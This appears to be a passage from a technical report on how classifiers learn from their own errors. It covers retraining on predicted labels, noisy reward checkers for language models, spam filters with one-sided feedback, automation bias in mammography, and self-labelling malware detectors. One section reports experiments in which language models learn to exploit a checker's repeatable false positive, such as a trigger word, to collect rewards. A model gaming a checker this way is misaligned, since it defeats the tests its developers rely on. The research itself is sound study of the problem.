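Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) prove in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* that a model can become more accurate by learning from its own predictions. They start with data in which every label has the same chance of being wrong, below one half, independently of the others. Some organisations produce such data when they flip labels at random before training to protect people's privacy. The researchers train a model on these labels, have it predict a label for each training case, and train it again on the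 predictions.

Their proof covers two classes that have a gap between them and can be separated by a straight boundary. With d features and a flip rate of r, retraining raises accuracy if r is close enough to one half and the number of training cases is between about d/(1 − 2r)², times a logarithmic factor, and about d²/(1 − 2r)², ignoring constants. The benefit grows with the amount of noise and the distance between the classes.

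If 40% of the labels on 1,000 similar positive cases far from the decision boundary are flipped at random, the data contain 600 correct labels and 400 wrong ones. A classifier that can't fit each case separately follows the majority and predicts "positive" for all 1,000, so its predictions are better training labels than the ones it started with. In an illustration by Das and colleagues, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the classes were far apart, but didn't improve it when they were close together.

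An error feedback loop violates the assumption that errors are independent of the case. If the 1,000 similar cases are negatives that score just above the threshold and the propagation probability p is 1, all of their labels are wrong, and a classifier that follows the majority will repeat the mistake.

With a lower p, retraining can improve the classifier again. If p is 0.25 in a region where nearly all cases are negative, about three-quarters of the labels there are still correct, and they can outweigh the wrong ones in retraining. Near the boundary, fewer wrong labels are enough to make positive labels the majority, because the true positives there are labelled positive too.

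Das and colleagues' result doesn't automatically extend to further rounds of retraining. Their proof requires random flips in the starting labels, but a further round would start with the first trained model's predictions. Their analysis shows that this model is more likely to be wrong about cases near the boundary, so the errors in its predicted labels depend on the case.

They also tested a more selective method, which retrains only on cases where the model's prediction agrees with the given label. It improved accuracy by 6.4% on a 100-class image dataset and by 11.7% on news articles. Agreement is useful evidence there because the random label flips are independent of the model. In an error feedback loop, the given label may come from the previous version of the same classifier, which probably made the same mistake, so the filter would keep the false positives.

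### Language models and automatic checkers

Researchers have recently used language models to test what happens when a learner receives false approvals from outside. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model learns to write programs or solve mathematical problems by producing several answers to each task. An automatic checker, such as a set of software tests, accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. A false positive here is a wrong answer that the checker accepts.

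The checker usually stays fixed while the language model learns, so this is only part of an error feedback loop. It still shows when a learner can recover from wrong approvals and when it starts to optimize for them.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, claim that the outcome depends on the sign of one number:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate.

These are the shares of right and wrong answers, respectively, that the checker accepts. The training method they analyse compares answers to the same task and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If w is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, their simplest equation is

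dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the rewards vary. Everything on the right except J is positive. Wrong answers therefore die out when J is above zero and take over when it is below zero. At zero, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and there is nothing to learn from.

This condition can hold even when most rewards go to wrong answers. Suppose 10% of the answers are right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 9 right and 27 wrong, so three-quarters of the rewards go to wrong answers. But J is 0.6, and the theory predicts improvement, because a right answer is three times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. Kalal and colleagues' symmetric checkers needed a precision above one half because each of their decisions replaced a label, whereas here training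 compares rewards.

Rad and colleagues tested the claim on a language model with 3 billion parameters, using 10,239 Python problems for training and 594 for validation. They treated the software tests' verdicts as correct and flipped some of them at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 training steps per run. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the start.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
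|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction around zero is clear, but the table reports only one negative value of J. Rad and colleagues note that a declining model may write answers that exceed the length limit. These answers receive no reward even if they would have been right, which lowers J further and could explain some of the collapse.

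They also claim that noise with a positive J affects the speed of learning but not the final accuracy. This follows from the equation, but the experiment was too short to confirm it. The models with noisy rewards were still behind when training ended.

Although both settings have J = 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones, and the equation may explain why. If about 87% of answers are wrong at the start, the rewards vary much more when the checker accepts 70% of the wrong ones. This makes σ about 2.3 times as large and slows learning by the same factor. Rad and colleagues instead cite their formula for late training, but that formula predicts faster progress for this checker, which never rejects a right answer.

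In the theory, developers can make a collapse less severe by adding a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. When J is negative, the model then settles below its starting level instead of losing all its ability. The original model limits the drift, much as fresh human labels do in Taori and Hashimoto's bound.

Other experiments disagree about how much harm random noise does. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. With noise rates up to 20%, the average result was within one percentage point of training without noise, and at 30% within about two. They caution that larger losses are possible and that these figures don't establish a general threshold. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the opposite view in its title,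 and rechecks the training data to make sure that supposedly wrong labels aren't correct by accident. Such labels could make a model look more robust than it is.

The boundary at J = 0 isn't exact either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites work by Shao and colleagues in which purely random rewards produced large gains on a mathematics test because of a side effect of the training algorithm. An improving score therefore doesn't prove that the checker is informative.

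### Errors that repeat

With random noise, a checker may accept a wrong answer on one attempt and reject it on the next, but a real software test that passes a faulty program will pass it every time. An average J can hide such repeatable errors. If a checker accepts all right answers and rejects almost all wrong ones, but always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, J is close to 1 overall but zero for that kind of error.

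*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests errors that follow a rule, such as a false positive triggered by the word "python". When the trigger always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and one model began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the error, and training was almost as good as with a perfect checker.

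This pattern fits Rad and colleagues' theory if J is calculated separately for each kind of error. If the checker accepts every right answer, J for the triggered answers is 0 when the rule always works, 0.2 when it works 80% of the time and 0.5 when it works 50% of the time. When J is 0, a right answer has no advantage over a triggered wrong one, and adding a word is presumably easier to learn than solving the problem.

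Errors that repeat don't always grow, though. Zhang compared training with the original tests for 250 Python tasks, about three per task, to training with about 105 additional tests per task. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps in each of five runs. Zhang specified the main analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose favourable results afterwards.

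The original tests accepted many programs that failed the additional ones, which inflated the rewards by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these acceptances and found that about 48% were of incorrect programs. In the other cases, the additional tests may have been at fault. Even so, the model trained with the original tests finished only 0.20 points behind on new tasks, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap.

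During training, the share of false positives stayed flat in two of the three model families that Zhang tested and declined in the third. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones. The models were small and the training runs short, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models.

The two experiments differ in whether an error on one task helps on another. A model that learns to write a word that fools the checker is rewarded on every task. In Zhang's largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different and none showed signs of deliberate cheating, so a model that learned one of them would gain little on the next task. This explanation is inferred from two quite different experiments, but it agrees with the seven-band example, where errors spread only between neighbouring bands.

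Developers can find such weak points before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. These counts predicted well which tasks would later produce the most false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 means identical order). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes correcting the rewards, using separate rates for false positives and false negatives. Its two corrections improved training with both artificial and real checker errors. But a single pair of rates is an average, so it is least informative when the errors are concentrated in a few kinds of answer.

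The same problem limits how much we can learn from J about a classifier that trains on its own false positives. For the records as a whole, J is 1 minus the product of the false positive rate and p. Adam and colleagues compared a model with a false positive rate of 10% and p = 1 to one with a rate of 20% and p = 0.5. J is 0.9 for both, but the second model deteriorated considerably less.

The difference between the two models appears when J covers only the flagged cases. J is then 1 − p, which is 0.5 for the second model and zero for the first.

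## Why can the errors stay unseen until something fails?

To calculate J for the flagged cases, developers would have to know which are really positive. If they knew that, they could correct the records and end the loop. Instead, they usually have test results, user reports, reviewers' decisions and an occasional complaint. Each of these can miss the feedback loop's errors for a different reason.

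### Testing a classifier against its own mistakes

Developers normally hold back part of their labelled data, train the classifier on the rest, and compare its answers with the labels they held back. Once a deployed classifier has influenced the records, the held-back cases contain the same kind of wrong labels as the training cases. A classifier that has learned these errors passes the test by repeating them.

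In the seven-band example, recorded precision was 100% in every round. Accuracy is misleading too. Suppose that after each round the developers compare the classifier's decisions with the outcomes on record for the same 700 cases:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the recorded labels | 84% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy against the true labels | 75% | 74% | 69% | 69% |

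The recorded accuracy rises because the feedback loop makes difficult cases look easy. In band 4, 32 of 100 cases are truly positive, so a classifier that treats the whole band alike can be right about at most 68. Once it flags the band, all 100 cases are recorded as positive, and it appears to be right about every one.

Adam and colleagues also warn that a model can get worse while its performance on the observed labels stays stable or even improves, but they don't plot observed performance against true performance.

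In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam ran several versions of SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, on all 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004, in order. After every message, one version received its own verdict back as if it were the correct answer. It made no mistakes when measured against those verdicts, but it was wrong about 3,256 messages (6.63%) when measured against carefully checked labels. The same filter with correct feedback was wrong about 611 (1.24%).

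The self-taught filter still improved over the eight months, as the estimated share of spam it missed fell from 18% to under 3%. Nearly all of its errors were missed spam. It put 10 good messages in the spam folder, compared with 6 for the filter with correct feedback. SpamAssassin combines a learning component with hand-written rules that never change, and those rules probably kept its errors from building up, much as fresh human labels limit drift in other systems. The experiment is good evidence that a filter's own records can hide its errors, but the hidden errors did not grow in this case.

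Wrong test labels can make a classifier look worse as well as better. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) consider a filter that is wrong about 0.5% of messages. If 6% of the test labels are wrong, the filter's measured error rate will be between 5.5% and 6.5%. A filter with twice as many errors would have a measured rate between 5% and 7%, so the test could easily rank the worse filter higher.

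The ranges arise because a filter and a label that are both wrong about a message agree with each other, and the test counts the answer as correct. If e is the filter's error rate, l is the error rate of the labels, and b is the share of messages on which both are wrong, the measured error rate is

e + l − 2b.

With e = 0.5% and l = 6%, the measured error rate is 6.5% if the filter's errors never coincide with wrong labels and 5.5% if they always do. When the filter supplies all the labels itself, e, l and b are equal, so the measured error rate is zero however bad the filter is.

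If the two kinds of error are unrelated, b is e × l. Anyone who knows how often the labels are wrong can then estimate the filter's true error rate, and a larger test set makes the estimate more precise. Cormack and Kołcz cite Lam and Stork for this, and for the caveat that only wide bounds on that rate are possible if the errors may be correlated. A larger test set doesn't solve that problem because it contains no information about b.

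Hospitals often test a model before launch in a silent trial, in which it makes predictions for real patients but clinicians don't see them. Because nobody acts on the predictions, the model can't affect its own labels, as it can after launch. This keeps the trial's outcomes sound, but as Adam and colleagues point out, it also means that a silent trial can't reveal error amplification.

### The spam folder that nobody opens

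Many systems learn the true label only for cases that the classifier decided one way, which is called one-sided feedback. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, model this as a program that accepts or rejects each case and receives the right answer only after accepting. Similarly, someone sorting apples has to taste an apple to find out whether it is rotten, so they never learn if they have thrown away a good one.

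A spam filter accepts a message by delivering it. A user who reads the inbox but never opens the spam folder will notice every spam message that gets through, and none of the good messages that don't. (Papers on this subject usually call the accepted class positive. Here the positives are still the flagged messages.)

Sculley tested learning methods for this situation in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) and found that it can cripple the Perceptron, a classic program that adjusts only after a mistake. This is probably because the only mistakes reported to it are spam messages in the inbox, and each one makes it flag more mail. Reports of good messages in the spam folder would make it flag less, but nobody sends them.

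Helmbold and colleagues proposed a way to adapt any learning program to one-sided feedback. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) describes the adapted program as randomly accepting some cases it would otherwise reject, and doing so less often over time. A spam filter would deliver some suspicious messages to find out whether they are spam. Sculley found that this method used more labels than necessary. Programs that also adjust themselves after a correct answer, if the score was close to the threshold, did better without being adapted to one-sided feedback. In such a program, a good message that only just reached the inbox lowers the spam scores of similar messages.

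Jiang and colleagues prove that a greedy learner can nevertheless get stuck permanently. Such a learner refits its model to all the labels it has collected and accepts a case whenever its best estimate is above a cutoff. To illustrate the proof, suppose a tenth of a bank's loan applicants belong to a group that shares no features with the other applicants, so the bank learns nothing about the group by lending to the others. The group is worth lending to because its average return is 0.2 above the bank's cutoff, but individual returns have a standard deviation of 1.

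If the bank starts with 25 past loans to this group, its estimate of the average has a standard error of 1/√25, or 0.2, so the estimate has a 16% chance of falling below the cutoff. If it does, the bank rejects the entire group, sees no more repayments from it, and so never corrects the estimate. Its losses grow in proportion to the number of applicants. If the estimate is too high instead, the bank goes on lending, and the repayments soon correct it.

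This seems to conflict with Sculley's result, since his successful filters were also largely greedy, but the difference probably lies in the data. Most words in a misfiled message also occur in mail that the filter delivers, so feedback on the inbox also corrects some of the errors in the spam folder. Jiang and colleagues' proof requires a group that has nothing in common with the accepted cases, and they mention minority groups among loan applicants as a likely example. False positives are therefore most likely to persist among people or messages unlike any that the system lets through.

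*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) identifies a weakness in each of the earlier remedies. Some assume that past decisions were largely accurate. Others assume that the past data already contain a good variety of outcomes, which is not true when a group has rarely been accepted. The rest accept many cases at the start to see what happens, and so make many bad decisions. The paper proposes a method that also collects the missing labels by exploration, but is designed to make fewer mistakes.

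*Deterministic Apple Tasting* presents the first widely applicable learner that handles one-sided feedback without making random choices. If one of the rules it can choose from is always right, its mistakes over T cases grow roughly as √(T log T). Going from 10,000 cases to 1,000,000 would then multiply the mistakes by only about 12. So learning from one-sided feedback is possible in principle, but the learner still has to accept some doubtful cases to find out about them, and a bank or a court may be unwilling to do that.

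### When silence counts as agreement

False positives feed back into training when the system treats a lack of feedback as agreement. If developers left out cases without feedback, the errors would persist but would not enter the training data as positives. Many email services learn from a "report spam" button and, as Cormack and Kołcz note, assume that any message nobody reports is good. Cormack and Lynam's user had set up SpamAssassin to add every verdict, spam or good, to its learning database unless he corrected it. Under that rule, a good message in a spam folder that nobody opens is certain to be learned as spam, so its propagation probability is 1.

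This user was unusually careful. He regularly looked through both folders and reported the errors he found. To check his work, Cormack and Lynam ran other filters on the same mail and asked him to recheck every message where a filter disagreed with his records. Of his 9,038 good messages, 8 were still in the spam folder. That is a minimum, because he would not have rechecked a message that he and all the filters had misjudged in the same way.

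None of the eight was a personal message, although about half of his good mail was personal. Three were automated messages from the same source on the same day. With so few cases this could be chance, but it would make sense if the remaining errors are mostly messages that nobody misses.

The user had also left 413 spam messages uncorrected in his inbox. About three-fifths were notices from mail servers about undeliverable spam that somebody had sent in his name. They arrived in a burst, and he skipped many without recording a judgement, so the filter recorded those as good mail.

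Users also make mistakes when they do respond. Cormack and Kołcz report error rates of 3% to 7% for people whom researchers asked to sort mail. Their own data include labels from a public project in which web users judged messages from the energy company Enron. According to the reference labels, 34,208 of the messages were good, and the users called 3,596 of these (10.5%) spam. They called only 4.2% of the spam good. If a filter had been trained on the users' labels, about one in ten good messages would have counted as spam in its training data, even if the filter itself had made no errors.

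Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, found that filters that were nearly perfect with correct labels did worse with mistaken ones, and some broke down. Several changes made the filters more robust to errors added at random, but mistakes by real users remained "a difficult challenge". Cormack and Kołcz add that one modified filter did well with random errors but only moderately with users' own. This fits the earlier finding that errors which follow a pattern are harder to resist than scattered ones, even when the pattern comes from people.

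### Reviewers who have seen the machine's answer

An organisation can avoid one-sided feedback by having people review every flagged case, but reviewers who see the classifier's label first may agree with it because of that. Psychologists call this tendency to favour a machine's suggestions automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested radiologists for automation bias. According to HealthDay (2023), 27 radiologists with different levels of experience read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and rated them on a standard scale called BI-RADS, with a rating suggested by an AI system. The suggestion was always correct for the first 10, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The other 40 tested how far they would follow it. Radiologists at every level of experience were prone to automation bias, so training and practice alone don't prevent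 it.

An experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* tracked readers' eyes. When the AI wrongly suggested that an image showed no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that a wrong AI suggestion affects where people look as well as how they judge what they see.

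These figures describe missed cancers, so they don't give the rate at which reviewers would confirm a false alarm. Reading test images in an experiment also differs from clinical work, where a mistake affects a patient. And people do contradict machines; the Toronto clinicians disagreed with 34 of 100 alerts. Still, the mammography experiments show that a reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence than a judgement made without the machine's answer, although the two look the same in the training data.

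Even good reviewers may not be enough when the sought class is rare. In the earlier example of a database of 1,000,000 people, the classifier produced 900 true hits and 9,990 false ones. Suppose reviewers keep all the true hits and remove some of the false ones:

| False hits that reviewers remove | False hits left | Share of confirmed positives that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,990 | 92% |
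| 50% | 4,995 | 85% |
| 90% | 999 | 53% |
| 99% | 100 | 10% |

At 90%, the reviewers reject 8,991 of the 10,890 people the classifier flagged, about five out of every six. More than half of the people they confirm still don't belong to the sought class, though anyone watching would think the review was strict.

Automation bias can make this result much worse. Suppose the reviewers would catch 90% of the false hits if they examined every case properly, but they accept the classifier's label without doing so in 30% of cases. They then remove only 63% of the false hits, which leaves 3,696 instead of 999, and 80% of the confirmed positives are wrong.

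Reviewers who reject five out of six flags would probably learn to distrust the classifier, which should weaken the bias. The bias is likely to be stronger when the classifier is usually right, because reviewers then have good reason to trust it and little practice at finding its errors. There would be fewer false positives, but reviewers might accept a larger share of them. The mammography experiments don't show whether the total accepted would rise or fall.

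A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, even without automation bias. Cormack and Kołcz took two of the web users' labels for each of 80,476 Enron messages, using one as the ordinary label and the other as a second opinion. In their tables, the first label was wrong for 5,535 messages, the second for 5,512, and both for 1,467. If the mistakes had been unrelated, both labels would have been wrong for only about 380. Some messages probably confuse almost everybody, and some of the reference labels may be wrong.

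In these data, the second label repeated 27% of the first one's errors. If two reviewers of the database each removed 90% of the false hits independently, 100 false hits would remain. If the second reviewer instead repeated 27% of the first one's errors, about 265 would remain, and 23% of the confirmed positives would be wrong instead of 10%. The cases that fool a classifier may well confuse people too, which could make the overlap larger.

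### How an error comes to light

Once test data, users and reviewers have all missed an error, only an event outside the system can expose it. Suppose each error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exposed in this way, independently of the others. The chance that none has come to light after n errors is 0.999ⁿ:

| Errors so far | Chance that none has come to light |
|---|---|
| 500 | 61% |
| 999 | 37% |
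| 3,000 | 5% |

There would thus be more than a one in three chance that all 999 false hits the reviewers left in the database would stay hidden. On average, one of them would be exposed, and the organisation could easily mistake it for an isolated error. At this exposure rate, one known error suggests about 1,000 unknown ones. An organisation can rarely make that estimate because it doesn't know the rate.

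The assumption of independence can make errors seem harder or easier to find than they are. Errors in a feedback loop resemble one another, so someone who investigates one case properly may uncover a whole group. But the whole group can also stay hidden if nobody has a reason to look at any of the errors in it.

An outcome that nobody can relabel can expose an error, for example when a suspect turns out to have been in hospital at the time of the crime, or when a patient whom the model had marked as dying recovers. Such an outcome shows the true label whatever the records contain, but it exposes an error only if it contradicts the classifier. If clinicians wrongly move a patient to palliative care and the patient dies early, the error stays hidden because the death agrees with the prediction.

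A complaint can also expose an error, but only if the person affected knows about the decision and can show it was wrong. The intended reader of a misfiled email doesn't know it exists, and the sender may take the silence for a lack of interest. Rejected loan applicants know about the decision but can't prove they would have repaid. A defendant held in custody because of a predicted offence has the same difficulty, since nobody can observe what would have happened after release.

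The complaint must then reach someone who will judge the case afresh and can correct the record. If the complaints office looks up the classifier's verdict or asks the reviewer who confirmed it, the office may repeat the same error.

Minor errors are unlikely to be exposed, because few people will spend much effort on them. Serious harm brings in lawyers, doctors, journalists, judges and others who don't depend on the system's records and may establish the facts themselves. The first visible error is therefore more likely to be a serious one.

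To see how strong this effect can be, suppose one error in 200 does serious harm, and one in 10 of these serious errors comes to light, compared with one in 2,000 of the rest. The overall exposure rate is again about 1 in 1,000. Serious errors make up only 0.5% of all errors, but about half of those that come to light. On average, the first exposure comes after about 1,000 errors, when about five people have already suffered serious harm.

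Outside auditors don't have to wait for harm or a complaint, because they choose which cases to examine. If 53% of the confirmed positives in the database are wrong, the chance that ten picked at random are all correct is less than 0.1%, so checking ten would almost certainly expose the problem. This works only if the auditors can find out the true labels without relying on the classifier or its records.

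## What happens when security software labels its own training data?

Security companies can usually find out what a file really is without their detector. An analyst can take a suspicious program apart, or the company can run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage, and watch what it does. But both methods are slow. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) explain in *ADAPT* that sandboxes can't keep up with the number of files that arrive every day, and that human analysts are even scarcer.

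Malware keeps changing. For *LFreeDA*, Li and Bertino (2025) collected Windows malware from March to December 2024 and sorted it into families of related programs. A typical month had about 100 families, 27% to 50% of which had not appeared in the previous month's collection.

A detector that nobody updates therefore quickly becomes less accurate. In one of the ADAPT tests, a detector trained on Android apps from 2012 missed an average of 43% of the malware that appeared from July 2013 to the end of 2018. When the researchers retrained it every month with true labels, it missed 18%. Few companies could label that many apps in time. Letting the detector label them is tempting because its pseudo-labels are free and available immediately.

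### DroidEvolver's five models

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *DroidEvolver*, presented an Android malware detector that updates itself this way. It works in four steps:

1. The developers train five linear models on labelled apps. A linear model gives each feature of an app, such as a system function it calls, a positive or negative weight and adds the weights up. A positive total points to malware.
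2. When a new app arrives, the system combines the five scores in a weighted sum, which gives the verdict.
3. The system checks whether any of the models has aged, meaning that its scores have drifted out of line. It leaves aged models out of the vote.
4. The system uses the verdict as a pseudo-label and adjusts the aged models to agree with it.

Nobody supplies labels after the first step. The design assumes that when the models disagree, those in the minority are out of date. This is plausible if the models go out of date at different times, but most of the models can also misclassify new software.

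Suppose five equally weighted models give a harmless app scores of +0.9, +0.5, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.4. The total is +1.1, so the verdict is "malware". If the system classes the last two models as aged, it retrains them with that label, although only they were right. Once their scores turn positive too, all five models will flag similar harmless apps.

Xu and colleagues started DroidEvolver with apps from 2011 and tested it on apps from later years. Its F1 score was on average 2.19 times as high as that of MaMaDroid, an earlier detector, and 10.21 times as high in the fifth year. An F1 score can't exceed 1, so MaMaDroid's must have fallen below 0.1 by then. The comparison therefore shows more about how badly MaMaDroid had aged than about how good DroidEvolver's own labels were.

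### Self-poisoning

*Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2021) re-examined how DroidEvolver updates itself. According to the ADAPT paper, DroidEvolver did much worse after Kan and colleagues corrected biases in the original experiments, such as an unrealistic ratio of harmless apps to malware. At some point its performance dropped suddenly and severely because it had been learning from its own wrong pseudo-labels, a problem malware researchers call self-poisoning.

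The ratio of malware to harmless apps matters because, as in the database of 1,000,000 people, false hits make up a larger share of all hits when the sought class is rare. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the malware and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless apps. Then 6% of its "malware" labels are wrong when half of the apps are malware, and 36% are wrong when only a tenth are. A test with too much malware therefore makes self-labelling look much safer than it would be in use.

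Kan and colleagues also proposed an improved version, DroidEvolver++, which changes how the five models vote and how the system uses pseudo-labels. It keeps a buffer of recent apps and updates a model when its predictions on them become too inconsistent. But the ADAPT paper reports that when DroidEvolver++ had only pseudo-labels to learn from, it still deteriorated rapidly after a short period.

A later comparison supports this. *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) tested DroidEvolver++ on Android apps from 2020 and 2021, with and without updates to its five models. With the updates, its average F1 score was only 23.3%, which was 2.65% lower than without them.

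The ADAPT tests, which used five collections of files, also measured false positive rates. DroidEvolver++ wrongly flagged 7.8% of harmless apps in the newer of two Android collections, 15% and 25% of harmless files in two Windows collections, and 19% of harmless PDFs. It was designed for Android, so the Windows and PDF results may not be an entirely fair test of it. In the older Android collection, it flagged only 0.33% of harmless apps but missed two-thirds of the malware.

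In the same tests, Alam and colleagues also tried a random forest that adjusts after every file, which they had modified to learn from its own confident predictions. On Windows programs from 2018, it flagged 91.8% of the harmless files as malware. On PDFs, it flagged almost no harmless files but missed 80% of the malware.

Both results resemble Davisson and Schwartz's runaway, in which the classifier ends up giving every input the same label. The directions also fit, since malware made up just over half of the labelled Windows files and about 5% of the labelled PDFs. This is only an inference from the averages. Alam and colleagues mention both self-poisoning and sensitivity to the threshold as reasons for the Windows result, and they had chosen the settings on a different collection of Windows files.

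### A lower standard for malware than for harmless files

MORPH and ADAPT both try to limit self-poisoning by choosing pseudo-labels more carefully. Both observe that malware changes faster than harmless software because its developers are trying to avoid detection. As a detector ages, most of its errors are therefore missed malware, and it often assigns low confidence to the new malware it does detect. Retraining it only on its most confident predictions would teach it little about new malware.

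MORPH, which uses a neural network, therefore selects malware and harmless files differently. Each month it picks files at random from those to which the network assigns a malware probability above 0.6. It then adds an equal number of files to which the network assigns the highest probability of being harmless. Half of every training batch consists of original files with true labels.

Alam and colleagues justify the low threshold by arguing that false positives are rare, so even an uncertain malware verdict is probably right. But harmless apps far outnumber malicious ones. In the later ADAPT tests, which used the same Android collection without duplicates, a neural network that was never updated flagged 0.57% of the harmless apps and found 30% of the malware. With 20,106 harmless apps and 822 malicious ones, that is roughly 115 false positives and 248 true ones. Nearly a third of the flagged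 apps would be harmless, and the share is probably higher among those the network was unsure about.

MORPH still did better than the same network without updates. Over almost two years of Android apps, updating raised the average F1 score by 4.07% and reduced the share of missed malware by 14.78%. MORPH's average F1 score was 53.8%, more than twice that of DroidEvolver++. Over 22 months of Windows files, updating raised the F1 score by only 0.83%. Alam and colleagues noticed slight self-poisoning towards the end of the Android test, much later than in earlier systems.

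The MORPH paper gives false positive rates only in charts, but it describes one clear increase. It occurred when the network was trained on only five families of Windows malware, the setting in which it had the most to learn from its own labels. MORPH's updates raised the F1 score by 36.6%, but the updated network also flagged more harmless files than the original, especially in the later months.

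ADAPT adjusts its standards as it goes. It has one threshold for malware and another for harmless files, and each month it moves both towards the model's average confidence in that class:

new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × old threshold,

where λ controls the speed of adjustment. With a malware threshold of 0.70, an average confidence of 0.60 and λ = 0.2, the new threshold is 0.68. The system thus accepts weaker evidence of malware as the model becomes less sure, which helps it follow new malware but also lets in more false positives.

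ADAPT takes two further steps meant to make the labels more reliable. It creates altered copies of files and keeps a copy only if the current model gives it the same label as the original. It also uses mixup, which trains the model on blends of two files with blended labels and brings its confidence closer to how often it is right.

The table shows results for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Each cell gives the average F1 score followed by the false positive rate, both in per cent.

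| Test data | Test period | Never updated | Updated by ADAPT | Updated with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–2021 | 18 months | 44.9 / 0.66 | 57.1 / 0.24 | 68.3 / 0.52 |
| Android apps, 2013–2018 | 5½ years | 66.5 / 0.97 | 73.2 / 2.26 | 85.5 / 0.67 |
| Windows programs, 2018 | 11 months | 92.3 / 3.58 | 93.5 / 4.45 | 93.1 / 3.46 |
| Windows programs, 2020 | 6 months | 99.2 / 0.30 | 99.6 / 0.24 | 99.6 / 0.21 |
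| PDF documents, 2012 | 6 weeks | 97.9 / 0.14 | 98.6 / 0.10 | 99.2 / 0.09 |

ADAPT improved the F1 score in all five rows and reduced false positives in three. The most important exception is the long Android test, where the false positive rate more than doubled. Applied to the whole test set, these averages mean that ADAPT found about 2,800 more malicious apps and raised about 2,300 more false alarms. Retraining with true labels found even more malware and reduced the false alarms, so wrong pseudo-labels probably caused the extra false alarms.

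In Alam and colleagues' test, ADAPT accepted a malware label at a confidence of about 0.7 but required about 0.97 for a harmless one. It labelled harmless apps as malware much more often than it labelled malware as harmless, and the false malware labels increased over time, especially after four years. The other tests lasted 18 months at most, so they couldn't have shown such a late rise.

Wrong labels didn't always have this effect. A neural network updated by ADAPT also trained on many of them during the long test, but its false positive rate fell from 1.67% to 0.81%. Alam and colleagues suggest that wrong labels affect neural networks less when the networks also train on altered copies of the files. But in the intensive-care simulations, the feedback loop harmed the more flexible networks most. ADAPT's networks kept training on the original, correctly labelled apps, and at first they probably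 received far fewer wrong labels than the simulated hospital did.

### Where true labels were still needed

MORPH and ADAPT keep the original labelled files and use them in every update. ADAPT also tests updating XGBoost without them. On the newer Android apps, this worked well in the first year, with an F1 score only 1.76% below that of the version that kept the files. On the older collection, it was slightly better than no updating for 18 months, but its F1 score averaged 61.2% over the longer test, compared with 66.5% for the model that was never updated. Correct old labels seem to limit errors here too, as they did when Adam and colleagues added new patients to their original data instead of replacing it.

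The researchers also needed true labels to choose the settings. For the Android tests, they tried 200 combinations on six months of labelled apps that came after the training data. A company that copied the method would have to label a similar set of files, or use someone else's thresholds without knowing whether they suit its own files.

A few true labels helped far more than many pseudo-labels. Each month, Alam and colleagues gave XGBoost the true labels of the 50 apps it had classified with the least certainty, which were less than 5% of the new apps.

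| | Android apps, 2020–2021 | Android apps, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 57.1 / 0.24 | 73.2 / 2.26 |
| 50 true labels a month | 81.3 / 0.14 | 88.7 / 0.36 |
| 50 true labels a month and pseudo-labels | 81.7 / 0.16 | 89.4 / 0.79 |

Once XGBoost had the 50 true labels, pseudo-labels raised its F1 score by less than one point, and on the older collection they more than doubled its false positive rate. A company that can afford 50 well-chosen labels a month therefore has little reason to risk self-labelling, unless missed malware does it much more harm than false alarms.

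MORPH's tests were more favourable to mixing true labels with pseudo-labels. Alternating between months with 100 true labels and months with pseudo-labels gave results comparable to using true labels every month, with half the labelling effort. But the researchers caution that a detector can't adapt to an entirely new kind of malware on its own, because it must correctly label at least some of the new files as malware before it can learn from them.

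### Starting again from labelled files

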